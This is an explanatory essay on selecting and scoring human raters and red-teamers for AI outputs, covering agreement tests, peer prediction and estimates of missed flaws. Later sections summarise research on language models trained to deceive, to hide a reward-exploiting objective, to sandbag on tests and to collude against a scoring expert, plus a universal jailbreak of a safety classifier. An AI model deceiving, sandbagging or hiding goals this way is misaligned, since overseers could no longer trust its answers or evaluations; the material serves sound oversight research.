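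Apartsin and Aperstein recommend choosing judges from different AI companies because such judges are less likely to share errors. A developer could similarly recruit people who trained in different places and learned the rubric from different instructors. This seems worth doing, but people with different backgrounds can still make the same mistakes. The forecasters who rated each other's rationales shared a preference for longer ones, which averaging their ratings couldn't remove.

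### Checking whether raters form blocs

With four or more raters, the developer can test for shared mistakes, because there are more facts than unknowns. If errors are independent, the products of *c* for opposite pairs should match. For Anna, Ben, Carla and Kate,

*c*(Anna, Carla) × *c*(Ben, Kate) = *c*(Anna, Ben) × *c*(Carla, Kate)

Kate is as accurate as Ben, and their mistakes are unrelated, so they agree on 68 per cent of proposals. The left side is 1 × 0.36, or 0.36, while the right side is 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.004. In a decent-sized sample, that difference is far too large to be luck, so some of the raters' mistakes are related.

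The test can't show which raters share mistakes. The same figures would appear if Anna and Carla shared a bad rule while Ben and Kate were good independent raters, or if Anna and Carla were always right while Ben and Kate were poor raters who tended to make the same mistakes. Walter and Irwig add that such tests may have too little power to detect dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as raters who improve over time.

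A few answers from a specialist would settle the matter. When Ben and Kate both disagree with Anna and Carla, Ben and Kate are right 93 per cent of the time. If a specialist worked out the answers to five such proposals, the chance that most would favour Ben and Kate is above 99 per cent. A handful of these seed questions can therefore anchor the whole model, and answering five would take 15 days if each takes three.

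In larger pools, a developer can search for clusters of raters who make similar decisions. Vach, Ganss and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, did this with 61 dental scientists, dentists and students. Each judged whether the enamel on 49 worn tooth surfaces had worn through to the dentine beneath. The researchers used only these decisions to find the clusters. They then used the right answers, which came from a later laboratory examination of the teeth, to compare the clusters' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on surfaces with and without exposed dentine.

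| Group | Raters | Balanced accuracy | Correlation between verdicts and tooth colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 15 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Cluster B | 5 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Cluster C | 5 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Cluster D | 6 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| All raters | 61 | 0.76 | Not reported |

The largest cluster was the most accurate, which is encouraging for methods that reward agreement. But the members of Cluster D also agreed closely with one another, and they were slightly less accurate than the average rater. They relied most on tooth colour, which seems to be useful only when raters don't rely on it too heavily. A developer who had recruited only people like them would have seen high agreement even though their judgments were mediocre.

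Vach and colleagues suggest interviewing the members of each cluster together to find out what they look for. With raters of AI outputs, the developer could also give each cluster matched pairs to see whether the clusters respond differently to length, tone or formatting. The clusters may be unreliable, because the search picked out groups with high agreement from a vast number of possible groups. Vach and colleagues say it is hard to judge whether the results are better than chance would produce.

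### The expert who disagrees with everyone

Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are ordinary, and typical raters judge 80 per cent of them correctly. The other 20 have a subtle flaw that typical raters catch only 30 per cent of the time. A new rater, Omar, is as accurate as the others on ordinary proposals but catches 90 per cent of the subtle flaws. Overall, Omar is right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a typical rater.

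Omar and a typical rater agree on 68 per cent of the ordinary proposals, as do any two typical raters. On the subtle flaws, typical raters agree with each other 58 per cent of the time but with Omar only 34 per cent. Omar's decision similarity is therefore about 61 per cent and everyone else's about 66 per cent, which ranks the best rater in the pool last. Kurvers and colleagues' formula assumes that a rater's accuracy is the same for every case, so it fails here even though the pool's average accuracy of 70 per cent appears to satisfy their condition. Dawid and Skene's model would do no better if it started from majority votes in a large pool, because it would count most of Omar's correct objections as false alarms.

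Some panels routinely exclude dissenters. *Tongue Image Database Construction Based on the Expert Opinions* describes a panel of 50 doctors of traditional Chinese medicine who rated features of tongue images. The researchers looked for "discordant" experts by comparing the panel's agreement with and without each member. This method detects anyone who differs from the rest, whether their reasons are good or bad.

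Most people who disagree with everyone are probably not like Omar. Vach and colleagues found 12 raters who didn't closely match any of the four clusters, and ten of them were less accurate than average. The other two had balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81, but they may have been lucky, because only five of the 49 surfaces had unexposed dentine and a single verdict on one of those could change a rater's score by 0.10. The 15 most accurate raters in the study didn't share a common approach either, so accurate raters didn't always agree with one another.

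A developer who drops every rater with low similarity will therefore remove mostly weak raters, along with the occasional person who sees what the others miss. That loss may be acceptable for labelling sentiment. For research proposals, where one missed flaw could do serious harm, the developer would do better to investigate raters with low similarity before dropping them. One check is whether a rater's dissents are concentrated in one type of proposal, since a careless rater's dissents would usually be scattered. The developer can also ask raters to predict how others will answer, because someone who expects to be in the minority may know why the majority is wrong.

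The quickest check is usually to ask the dissenter for a reason. The other raters can often verify a specific objection, even if nobody can say whether the whole experiment would work.

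## Scoring raters on how well they predict other raters

A rater who sees a subtle flaw can often guess that most people will miss it. The people who miss it can't make the matching guess, because they don't know there is anything to see. In slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate this with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many turns does it make? The obvious answer is three, the ratio of the radii, but the correct answer is four, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that many others will say three. Someone who says three has little reason to expect anyone to say four. (The puzzle appeared in the SAT, the US college admissions test, in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong too.)

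A developer can therefore ask each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how the other raters will answer. Omar had the lowest decision similarity in the pool because he catches flaws that most raters miss. Predicting the other raters' answers gives him a chance to show his knowledge.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Suppose 100 raters say whether a proposal has an adequate control condition and estimate what share of the raters will say yes. On average, they expect 75 per cent to say yes, but only 65 per cent do. "No" gets 35 per cent of the votes, more than the 25 per cent the raters expected, so the rule picks it as the "surprisingly popular" answer even though most raters said yes.

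To see why this can work, suppose everyone knows from experience that 45 per cent of proposals like this one have adequate controls, that 90 per cent of raters say yes when the controls are adequate, and that 65 per cent still say yes when the controls have a subtle flaw. By Bayes' rule, a rater inclined to say yes should put the chance that the controls are adequate at 53 per cent, and so expect about 78 per cent of raters to say yes. A rater inclined to say no should put it at 19 per cent and expect about 70 per cent to say yes. Because nobody is certain, every prediction lies between 65 and 90 per cent. The actual yes vote is therefore below the average prediction if the controls are flawed and above it if they are adequate.

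The rule works on a single question, whereas Dawid and Skene's model needs many similar ones. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for panel decisions about scientific merit, which is close to what the developer needs. They tested it on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art auction prices. According to MIT News, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2 per cent fewer than votes weighted by confidence. These are relative reductions, so if majority voting gave wrong answers to 30 questions in 100, the rule would still give wrong answers to about 24.

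Small panels make the rule much less reliable. With 100 raters who behave as described, it would miss a subtle flaw about 1 per cent of the time. With five, it would miss the flaw 43 per cent of the time, because four or five of them will often say yes by chance. That is still better than majority voting, which would miss the flaw 76 per cent of the time.

The rule can also pick a wrong answer that is more common than people realise. Suppose 20 of the 100 raters were taught, wrongly, that a comparison in an appendix never counts as a control. They say no and expect 25 per cent of the pool to agree. The other 80 have never heard this, so they say yes and expect only 5 per cent to say no. The average prediction for "no" is 9 per cent, but the real share is 20 per cent, so the rule picks "no", the wrong answer.

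### Scoring individuals from the same answers

Prelec had already published a way to score each person in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. It adds a score for the answer to a score for the prediction. If *x* is the share of people who chose an answer, *g* the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, and *p* the rater's own prediction, then

answer score = log(*x*/*g*), for the answer the rater chose

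prediction score = Σ *x* log(*p*/*x*), summed over all the answers

In the example with 65 per cent saying yes, the scores are as follows.

| Rater's answer | Predicted share saying yes | Answer score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 78% | −0.144 | −0.044 | −0.188 |
| No | 70% | 0.356 | −0.006 | 0.350 |

The raters who said no score better on both parts. Their answer was surprisingly popular, and their prediction was 5 points from the real share, compared with 13 for the other raters. But someone who said no by tossing a coin would get the same answer score as someone who had found the flaw, so the developer has to average scores over many questions to learn much about a particular rater.

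Omar should do well on the prediction part. Typical raters approve 70 per cent of proposals with a subtle flaw. Those who approve one probably take it for an ordinary sound proposal and expect 80 per cent of their colleagues to approve it. Omar recognises the kind of flaw and expects 70 per cent to approve it. His ten-point advantage is hard to detect in a small pool, though, because with 25 raters the share who approve any one proposal will vary by about 9 points through luck.

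### What other methods ask and assume

The Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*, which score people by how their reports relate statistically to other people's. Most of these methods don't ask raters to predict what others will report.

| Method | What a rater reports | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer, and the share expected to give each answer | The pool is large, and raters agree on how votes usually fall when each answer is true |
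| Peer prediction (original form) | An answer | The organiser knows how far one rater's answer should change the forecast of another's |
| Proxy scoring | A probability | The crowd's combined forecast is unbiased |
| Surrogate scoring | A probability | Questions are similar, raters' errors are unrelated, and the organiser knows whether "yes" is right more than half the time |
| Reciprocal scoring | A forecast of another group's forecast | The other group is accurate, and thinking about the question is the best way to predict it |

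In the original form of peer prediction, the organiser uses one rater's answer to forecast another's, then pays the first rater according to how good that forecast was. With the figures above, the organiser forecasts a 78 per cent chance that the next rater says yes if the first says "yes", and 70 per cent if the first says "no". If the organiser pays the logarithm of the probability given to the next rater's real answer, a rater who privately thinks "no" earns −0.61 on average by saying so and −0.63 by lying. Luck moves the payment on a single question by about twenty times this 0.02 difference, so few raters would notice the incentive to be honest.

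Proxy scoring treats the crowd's forecast as if it were the truth. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, give a forecast *y* the score 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *c* is the crowd's forecast. They first push the crowd's average *m* away from 50 per cent:

*c* = *m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²)

An average forecast of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent, because when people reach similar forecasts from separate evidence, their combined forecast should be more confident than any individual one. Witkowski and colleagues imagine a coin that lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time. Two people each toss it once in private and see heads, so each forecasts a 68 per cent chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who knew about both tosses would forecast 76 per cent.

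*Surrogate scoring* allows for a crowd that is often wrong. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, use a randomly chosen peer's answer as a stand-in for the truth and then correct for the peer's mistakes. If *S*(yes) and *S*(no) are the scores a forecast would get if the true answer were yes or no, *e*₁ is the chance that a peer says no when the truth is yes, and *e*₀ the chance that a peer says yes when the truth is no, then a rater whose peer says yes gets

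((1 − *e*₀)*S*(yes) − *e*₁*S*(no)) / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

and the formula for a peer who says no swaps the two answers. Take a rater who gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent. Using 1 minus the squared error, this forecast deserves 0.99 if the truth is yes and 0.19 if it is no. If peers are wrong 20 per cent of the time either way, the rater gets 1.26 when the peer says yes and −0.08 when the peer says no. When the truth is yes, these average 0.8 × 1.26 − 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.99, exactly as if the organiser had known the answer.

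Liu and colleagues estimate the peers' error rates from how often one, two and three randomly chosen peers say yes, much as consensus theory does. Like that theory, the method can't distinguish an honest pool from one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they believe, so the organiser has to know whether yes or no is more often the right answer. Correcting for the error rates also adds noise. If peers are right 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, a developer needs roughly nine times as many questions for the same precision.

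The assumption that raters' errors are unrelated matters most for rating AI outputs. Liu and colleagues write that without ground truth, no method can elicit honest forecasts from raters who have side information they could use to coordinate their reports. Raters could use the length of a proposal's appendix in this way.

In *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, people forecast what another group will forecast. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) explains that the group can be peers or people with a good record, and that the score is the squared distance between a person's forecast and the group's consensus. For example, a developer could ask candidates to predict the average verdict of three trusted specialists on a proposal. This would find candidates who think like the specialists, including where the specialists are wrong.

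### Tests on human forecasters

Researchers have tested proxy scores on people more thoroughly than the other methods, using forecasts whose outcomes later became known. Witkowski and colleagues mention hiring intelligence analysts as one use, since an agency can't wait for enough events to happen before making an offer. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community, and covered 426 forecasters and 98 questions. For 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, they compared proxy scores on up to 30 questions with actual accuracy on 30 others.

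With 30 questions, the proxy score picked the better forecaster an estimated 73 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for scores that used the real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy score did slightly better than scores that used the real outcomes, probably because a single outcome depends so much on luck, while the crowd's forecast doesn't jump to 0 or 100.

Other studies report correlations. The last column is more useful for hiring because it compares proxy scores on some questions with accuracy on different ones.

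| Study | Forecasters | Same questions | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasov and Himmelstein, all forecasts | 515 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Atanasov and Himmelstein, first forecasts only | 515 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* | 175 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Among Atanasov and Himmelstein's 515 forecasters, accuracy on one set of questions had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy on another, so the proxy score captured most of the information a track record would have provided. Intelligence test scores had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, and the correlations for self-rated expertise and advanced degrees were close to zero. The drop from 0.60 to 0.52 for first forecasts suggests that part of the higher figure came from people updating their forecasts, which a rater who judges each proposal once cannot do.

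In the third study, forecasters answered 11 questions on politics, the economy and COVID-19 five times, at three-week intervals. In *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), a talk on the experiment, Himmelstein and colleagues say the scores' main benefit was filtering out people who made large errors. Like short calibration tests, the scores separated weak forecasters from the rest better than they separated strong ones from each other.

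Fewer studies have tested how well people predict the crowd's answers than how close their own answers are to the crowd's. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein and colleagues asked people for their own forecasts and for what they expected others to believe, and found that the predictions about others could be used to score forecasters without rewarding dishonesty. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* collected both kinds of forecast from 894 people and found that comparing forecasters with their peers measured skill more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes.

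Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 sets of human forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that surrogate scores matched real accuracy slightly better than proxy scores did. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) treats those experiments as an early check on whether the scores particular people receive match the quality of their work. A developer needs to know this, but the theory doesn't guarantee it because the proofs are about average scores over many repetitions. Researchers have already used surrogate scores for questions that will never be answered. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using them to reward forecasts about whether published studies would replicate.

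These results are encouraging, but much of the evidence comes from one tournament, which also supplied one of the datasets on decision similarity. Its forecasters were told their real accuracy and could learn from it, and its crowd was usually a good guide to the truth. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) finds in simulations that people whose estimates converge tend to be more accurate when those estimates are independent and unbiased. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed barely more often than chance on their first ratings, so a consensus of such raters would be a much weaker proxy for the truth.

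### When one rater can predict another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen's slides give a simple rule for comparing two people. Alice and Bob each answer a question and predict the other's answer. If Alice predicts Bob's answer correctly and Bob gets hers wrong, Alice is the stronger expert. The idea is that someone with more information can work out what a person with less would say, but not the reverse. Qiu, Carroll and Allen stress that this holds only if both are honest, start from the same background beliefs and reason perfectly from what they know.

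Those are strong conditions, and the rule can go badly wrong without them. Suppose Bob approves a proposal whenever it has a section on controls, a crude method that makes him right 75 per cent of the time. Alice judges by instinct and is right 55 per cent of the time. After years of working with Bob, she predicts his verdicts correctly 95 per cent of the time, while he predicts hers only 55 per cent of the time. If the accuracy of her predictions is independent of the accuracy of his, then over 100 proposals Alice counts as the stronger expert under the rule about 43 times and Bob about 3 times. Alice comes out ahead because Bob's simple method makes even his errors easy to predict, while her own verdicts are erratic.

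A perfect reasoner in Alice's place would have noticed that Bob was right more often and copied him, but real people often know exactly what a colleague will say and wrongly think they know better. The developer can have people predict strangers' answers to remove the advantage of familiarity, although Bob's rule might still be easy to guess.

People can also cheat. If the developer rewards Alice for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict, she can predict him honestly but answer the questions at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore drop the separate predictions. Instead, a third party, Carol, reads Alice's answer and tries to predict Bob's, and the developer rewards Alice according to how much her answer helps Carol.

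### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu and colleagues turned this into a method for testing and training AI models. Several models answer a question in free text, usually 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning. Another model, which they call the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The second model's score is

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

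If reading the answer raises the probability from 10 to 40 per cent, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability to 5 per cent, the score is about −0.7. Each answer's final score combines the results for every other answer and every expert.

The models ranged in size from 135 million to 405 billion parameters, and the 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters.

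More surprisingly, peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the gap in ability between the expert and the models it scored grew, and it still worked when those models were over 100 times larger than the expert. By contrast, a model that graded answers directly, as an ordinary judge, did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The paper compares the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak one relies heavily on the witness, so honest testimony helps more, false testimony does more harm, and the scores for the two move further apart. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar trend with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which gave misleading answers without being explicitly told to.

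Scalable oversight needs weak overseers who can catch much stronger deceivers, but the detailed results are less clear-cut. Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores predicted whether individual answers were correct.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
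| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues say that all these correlations are low because correctness has only two values, but that can't be the whole explanation. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness.

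The pattern isn't smooth either. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model answered, one honestly and one deceptively, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80 per cent of questions, compared with 44 per cent for an expert with 3 billion and 74 per cent for one with 7 billion. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether an experiment would settle a question involves some reasoning like that in mathematics and biology and some judgment like that in the humanities and general knowledge, so it is hard to say which results it would resemble.

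All the participants in these experiments were models, so the experiments don't test whether the method can be used to choose human raters. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest adding people to the pool of reasoners to make it more varied and to represent human preferences, but they propose this as a way to train models. A developer could try something similar with human reviewers by having a small model predict one reviewer's written comments from another's. However, comments that follow the same template would help to predict each other whether or not the reviewers had understood the proposal. Human reviewers who are wrong are also usually mistaken rather than deceptive.

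Another problem is that Alice earns nothing for reporting information that is unrelated to anything the other raters know, because her answer won't help Carol predict theirs. A reviewer who is the only one to spot a missing control condition may be in this position. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and diverse pool of raters, so that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but they describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

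### Collusion, empty answers and extra work

Raters may not need to read the proposals to score well. Under the original form of peer prediction, honest raters in the example above score between −0.52 and −0.61 per question, but if everybody says yes to everything, each scores the logarithm of 0.78, or −0.25. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium* because the answers contain no information about the proposals and nobody gains by being the only one to answer honestly. Witkowski and colleagues note that proxy scoring has similar problems when the people being scored also supply the crowd's forecast, and that evidence is mixed on whether people exploit these problems in practice.

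Later methods reward empty answers less. Qiu and colleagues subtract what the expert could have predicted without the answer, so once the expert learns that everyone says yes, another "yes" scores nothing. Their theory shows that no participant gains by being the only one to deceive, but it doesn't cover groups that deceive together. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four models were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when the pool was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

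Human raters can produce the same effect without colluding. If they know their pay depends on matching the other raters, a rater who sees a flaw has a reason to report what the others will probably say instead. The developer then loses the dissent that the method was supposed to reveal. It is safer to collect raters' own verdicts first, pay a fixed rate for them, and use the scores only to decide whose work to review more closely.

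Asking for predictions also takes time. One extra minute on each of 200 proposals adds more than three hours per reviewer, and several reviewers have to read every proposal so that there are ratings to predict. The developer could ask for predictions on only 30 proposals and include some seed questions among them. If the reviewers who predict their colleagues best also get the most seed questions right, the developer has some reason to trust the predictions on the rest. Otherwise, those reviewers may just know their colleagues well.

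## Choosing red-teamers and interpreting a search that finds nothing

Most of the tests for raters give several people the same outputs. Red-teamers write their own prompts, so two of them can spend a week on one model without seeing any of the same outputs. The failures they find are often easier to check than a rater's verdicts, because the developer can repeat the prompt and see whether the model fails again. It is much harder to notice what they miss. Somebody can go back and dispute a rater's approval of a flawed proposal, but a red-teamer who never thinks of a certain kind of failure leaves no record of having missed it, so an empty report may mean that the model is safe or that the red-teamer is bad at searching.

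How much an empty report should reassure the developer depends on how likely the red-teamer was to find a flaw if there was one. If *f* is the chance, before the search, that the model has a particular serious flaw, and *d* is the chance that the red-teamer would find it, then the chance that the flaw is there after an empty report is

*f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*)

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of such a flaw. If the red-teamer would find it 90 per cent of the time, an empty report lowers the chance to 9 per cent. An identical report from a red-teamer who would find it only 20 per cent of the time lowers the chance only to 44 per cent, so that search was nearly worthless.

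### Why a count of successes misleads

Red-teaming takes at least four skills: finding failures, finding a variety of them, judging how serious they are, and describing them well enough for somebody else to reproduce them. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another.

| Red-teamer | Successes reported | Different flaws | Serious flaws | Flaws others could reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
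| Nina | 60 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paul | 12 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Rosa | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Nina found a way to make the model swear and used it on 58 topics. She has by far the most successes, and if the developer paid for each one, Paul would have a good reason to copy her. Rosa found the most serious flaws but kept poor notes, and developers struggle to fix failures they can't reproduce. Teaching Rosa to take notes is probably easier than teaching Nina to search more widely, which is a reason to keep the four scores separate instead of adding them up.

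Counting distinct flaws takes some judgment. One sensible rule is that two reports describe the same flaw if a single fix would stop both, but the developer may not know whether one fix is enough until somebody has written it.

Reproducing a failure can also take many attempts, because models give different answers to the same prompt. If a failure happens on one attempt in ten, a colleague who tries ten times has a 35 per cent chance of missing it, and needs 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Red-teamers should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

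A red-teamer's results also depend on the target model. Someone who spends a month on an easy model will look better than an equally good red-teamer who spends it on a hard one. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types they tested showed no such trend. They assigned people to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had. A developer who does the same can separate each person's skill from the weakness of the target, much as a Rasch model separates a rater's severity from the quality of the outputs.

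In this early study, a red team of 324 American crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things. About 50 of them made roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks, an average of over 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everybody else. This difference is in how much work people did, and most were paid for each set of five conversations they completed. But the researchers also fitted a statistical model to separate individual skill from other influences, and found that some people were much more effective than others.

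### Hiding a flaw for red-teamers to find

The most direct way to measure a red-teamer's detection rate is to plant flaws in a model, much as a developer can plant errors in proposals to test raters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not admit to. They taught it about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. In effect, its objective was to do whatever it believed would score well, whether or not users would want it.

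Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed.

Access probably helped a great deal, but with only one team in the restricted group, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from that of skill. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the restricted team. Developers should give everyone the same access when comparing people, and they need several teams at each level of access to measure how much it matters.

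The planted objective may also have been easier to find than a natural one. The training data contained documents about the reward models' supposed mistakes, which a team could find by searching the data. If a model picked up an objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

A good test should include some models with nothing wrong with them. Otherwise a red-teamer who always reports a hidden objective will get full marks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise that included such models. One team altered five models, making some of them deliberately underperform on tests, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not reliably tell them from the harmless ones. If the organisers had not known which models were underperforming deliberately, they might have mistaken that failure for evidence that all five were honest.

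Even a good result on planted flaws leaves a lot of uncertainty. Somebody who finds nine out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent, using the same interval as for seed questions. If the rate is 60 per cent, an empty report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 to 29 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the rate is 90. The range also applies only to flaws like the planted ones, which are limited to those the people planting them had thought of.

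### Estimating missed flaws from overlap

If two red-teamers search the same model separately, the developer can estimate how many real flaws they both missed. Suppose Quinn finds 20 flaws and Sami finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Quinn found 10 of Sami's 15, which suggests that Quinn finds about two-thirds of all flaws. If 20 is two-thirds of the total, there are about 30 flaws. In general,

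estimated total = (flaws found by Quinn × flaws found by Sami) / flaws found by both

which here is 20 × 15/10, or 30. Together they found 25 different flaws, so they probably missed about 5. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a later catch.

The calculation also gives each person's detection rate, 67 per cent for Quinn and 50 per cent for Sami, so it can help in choosing red-teamers as well as in judging the model. But the results depend heavily on the overlap.

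| Flaws in common | Estimated total | Found by either | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If the developer decides that two pairs of similar reports describe different flaws, the overlap drops from 10 to 8 and the estimated number of missed flaws doubles. Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. With an overlap of 10, a rough 95 per cent interval for the total runs from 25, the number already found, to 36, so Quinn and Sami may have missed anywhere from 0 to 11 flaws.

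The estimate assumes that Quinn is no more likely to find a flaw that Sami found than one that Sami missed. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and people with similar training tend to look in the same places. Suppose the model really has 60 flaws, and 30 of them are of kinds that neither Quinn nor Sami would think to look for. Of the other 30, Quinn finds two-thirds and Sami finds half. They will find 20 and 15 flaws, with about 10 in common, as before. The developer will estimate that Quinn and Sami missed 5 flaws, although they actually missed 35.

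If *q* and *s* are the two people's average chances of finding a flaw, and *c* is the covariance between those chances across all the flaws, the estimate will be about *qs*/(*qs* + *c*) times the true number. In this example *q* is 1/3, *s* is 1/4 and *c* is 1/12, so the estimate is half the true number. When people tend to find the same flaws, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low. Comparing notes during the search lowers it further.

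The estimate can also be too high. If Quinn tests only medical advice and Sami tests only computer code, their findings will have almost no overlap, however good both testers are. It therefore makes sense to choose people who work differently but give them the same area to search. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly says that outside testers can check a developer's safety conclusions by using methods the developer hasn't used.

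With more than two red-teamers, the developer can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao that gives a minimum instead of a best guess. If *k* people search, exactly one of them finds each of *a* flaws, and exactly two find each of *b* flaws, then they have missed at least about

((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *a*²/(2*b*)

For example, if five people search and 12 flaws turn up once and 6 turn up twice, they have probably missed at least 10. This formula works better when some flaws are harder to find than others, but it still can't count flaws that nobody could have found. Neither formula works if everyone finds nothing, because there is no overlap to measure, so the developer then needs planted flaws.

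### Having other people grade the findings

Someone also has to decide whether a reported failure is real. In the 2022 study, red-teamers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective, and let the red-teamers decide for themselves. A red-teamer with a high average could therefore have been good at attacking the model or just easily shocked.

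The researchers also used an AI model to score how harmless the assistant's replies were, but they had trained it on the red-teamers' own choices between pairs of replies, so it wasn't an independent check on what the red-teamers considered harmful. When other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about how successful the attacks had been.

A developer can reduce these problems by having other people grade the findings without knowing who made them, how the finder rated them or which model was involved. Putting every report into the same format helps keep a well-written account of a trivial failure from looking more important than a clumsy account of a serious one. The developer should also mix in ordinary conversations in which nothing went wrong, to check that graders aren't calling everything a failure.

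Graders need a definition of success before they start. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Graders could score likelihood and severity separately, since a raw tally counts a rude reply and a dangerously wrong drug dose as one success each, though the wrong dose is far more severe. If at least two graders score each finding, the developer can also measure their agreement. Agreement has the same weaknesses here as it does for raters, because graders who don't know a technical field may all mistake confident nonsense for dangerous expertise.

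Once the graders have finished, the developer can compare their severity scores with the red-teamer's own. A red-teamer who rates every failure as critical will waste other people's time, and one who rates a critical failure as minor may cause the developer to ignore it.

It is less clear how much expertise helps red-teamers. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the experts who tested DALL-E 2 reported some kinds of harm that their own crowdworkers didn't, such as copyright and trademark problems. OpenAI had picked those experts for their knowledge of particular fields, but they were also testing a system that makes pictures instead of text, so the difference may have had little to do with expertise. A fair comparison would give experts and crowdworkers the same model, the same time and the same blind graders.

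### How much an empty report covers

A large competition can still miss vulnerabilities. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a system that blocked dangerous requests. They offered rewards for a "universal jailbreak", a single method for getting past the safeguards on every question in a forbidden set. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found one. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week, and someone found a universal jailbreak.

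The first group may not have missed anything, because the systems were different. The prototype refused many harmless requests, which probably made it harder to get past, and Anthropic had corrected this in the newer version. 3,000 hours without a success on the prototype would therefore have been poor evidence that the newer version was safe. Ganguli and colleagues similarly found that their hardest model to attack tended to be harmless by being evasive. When a search finds nothing, the developer should check whether the model was still performing its ordinary tasks.

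If *n* randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 prompts, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, who choose prompts they expect to work.

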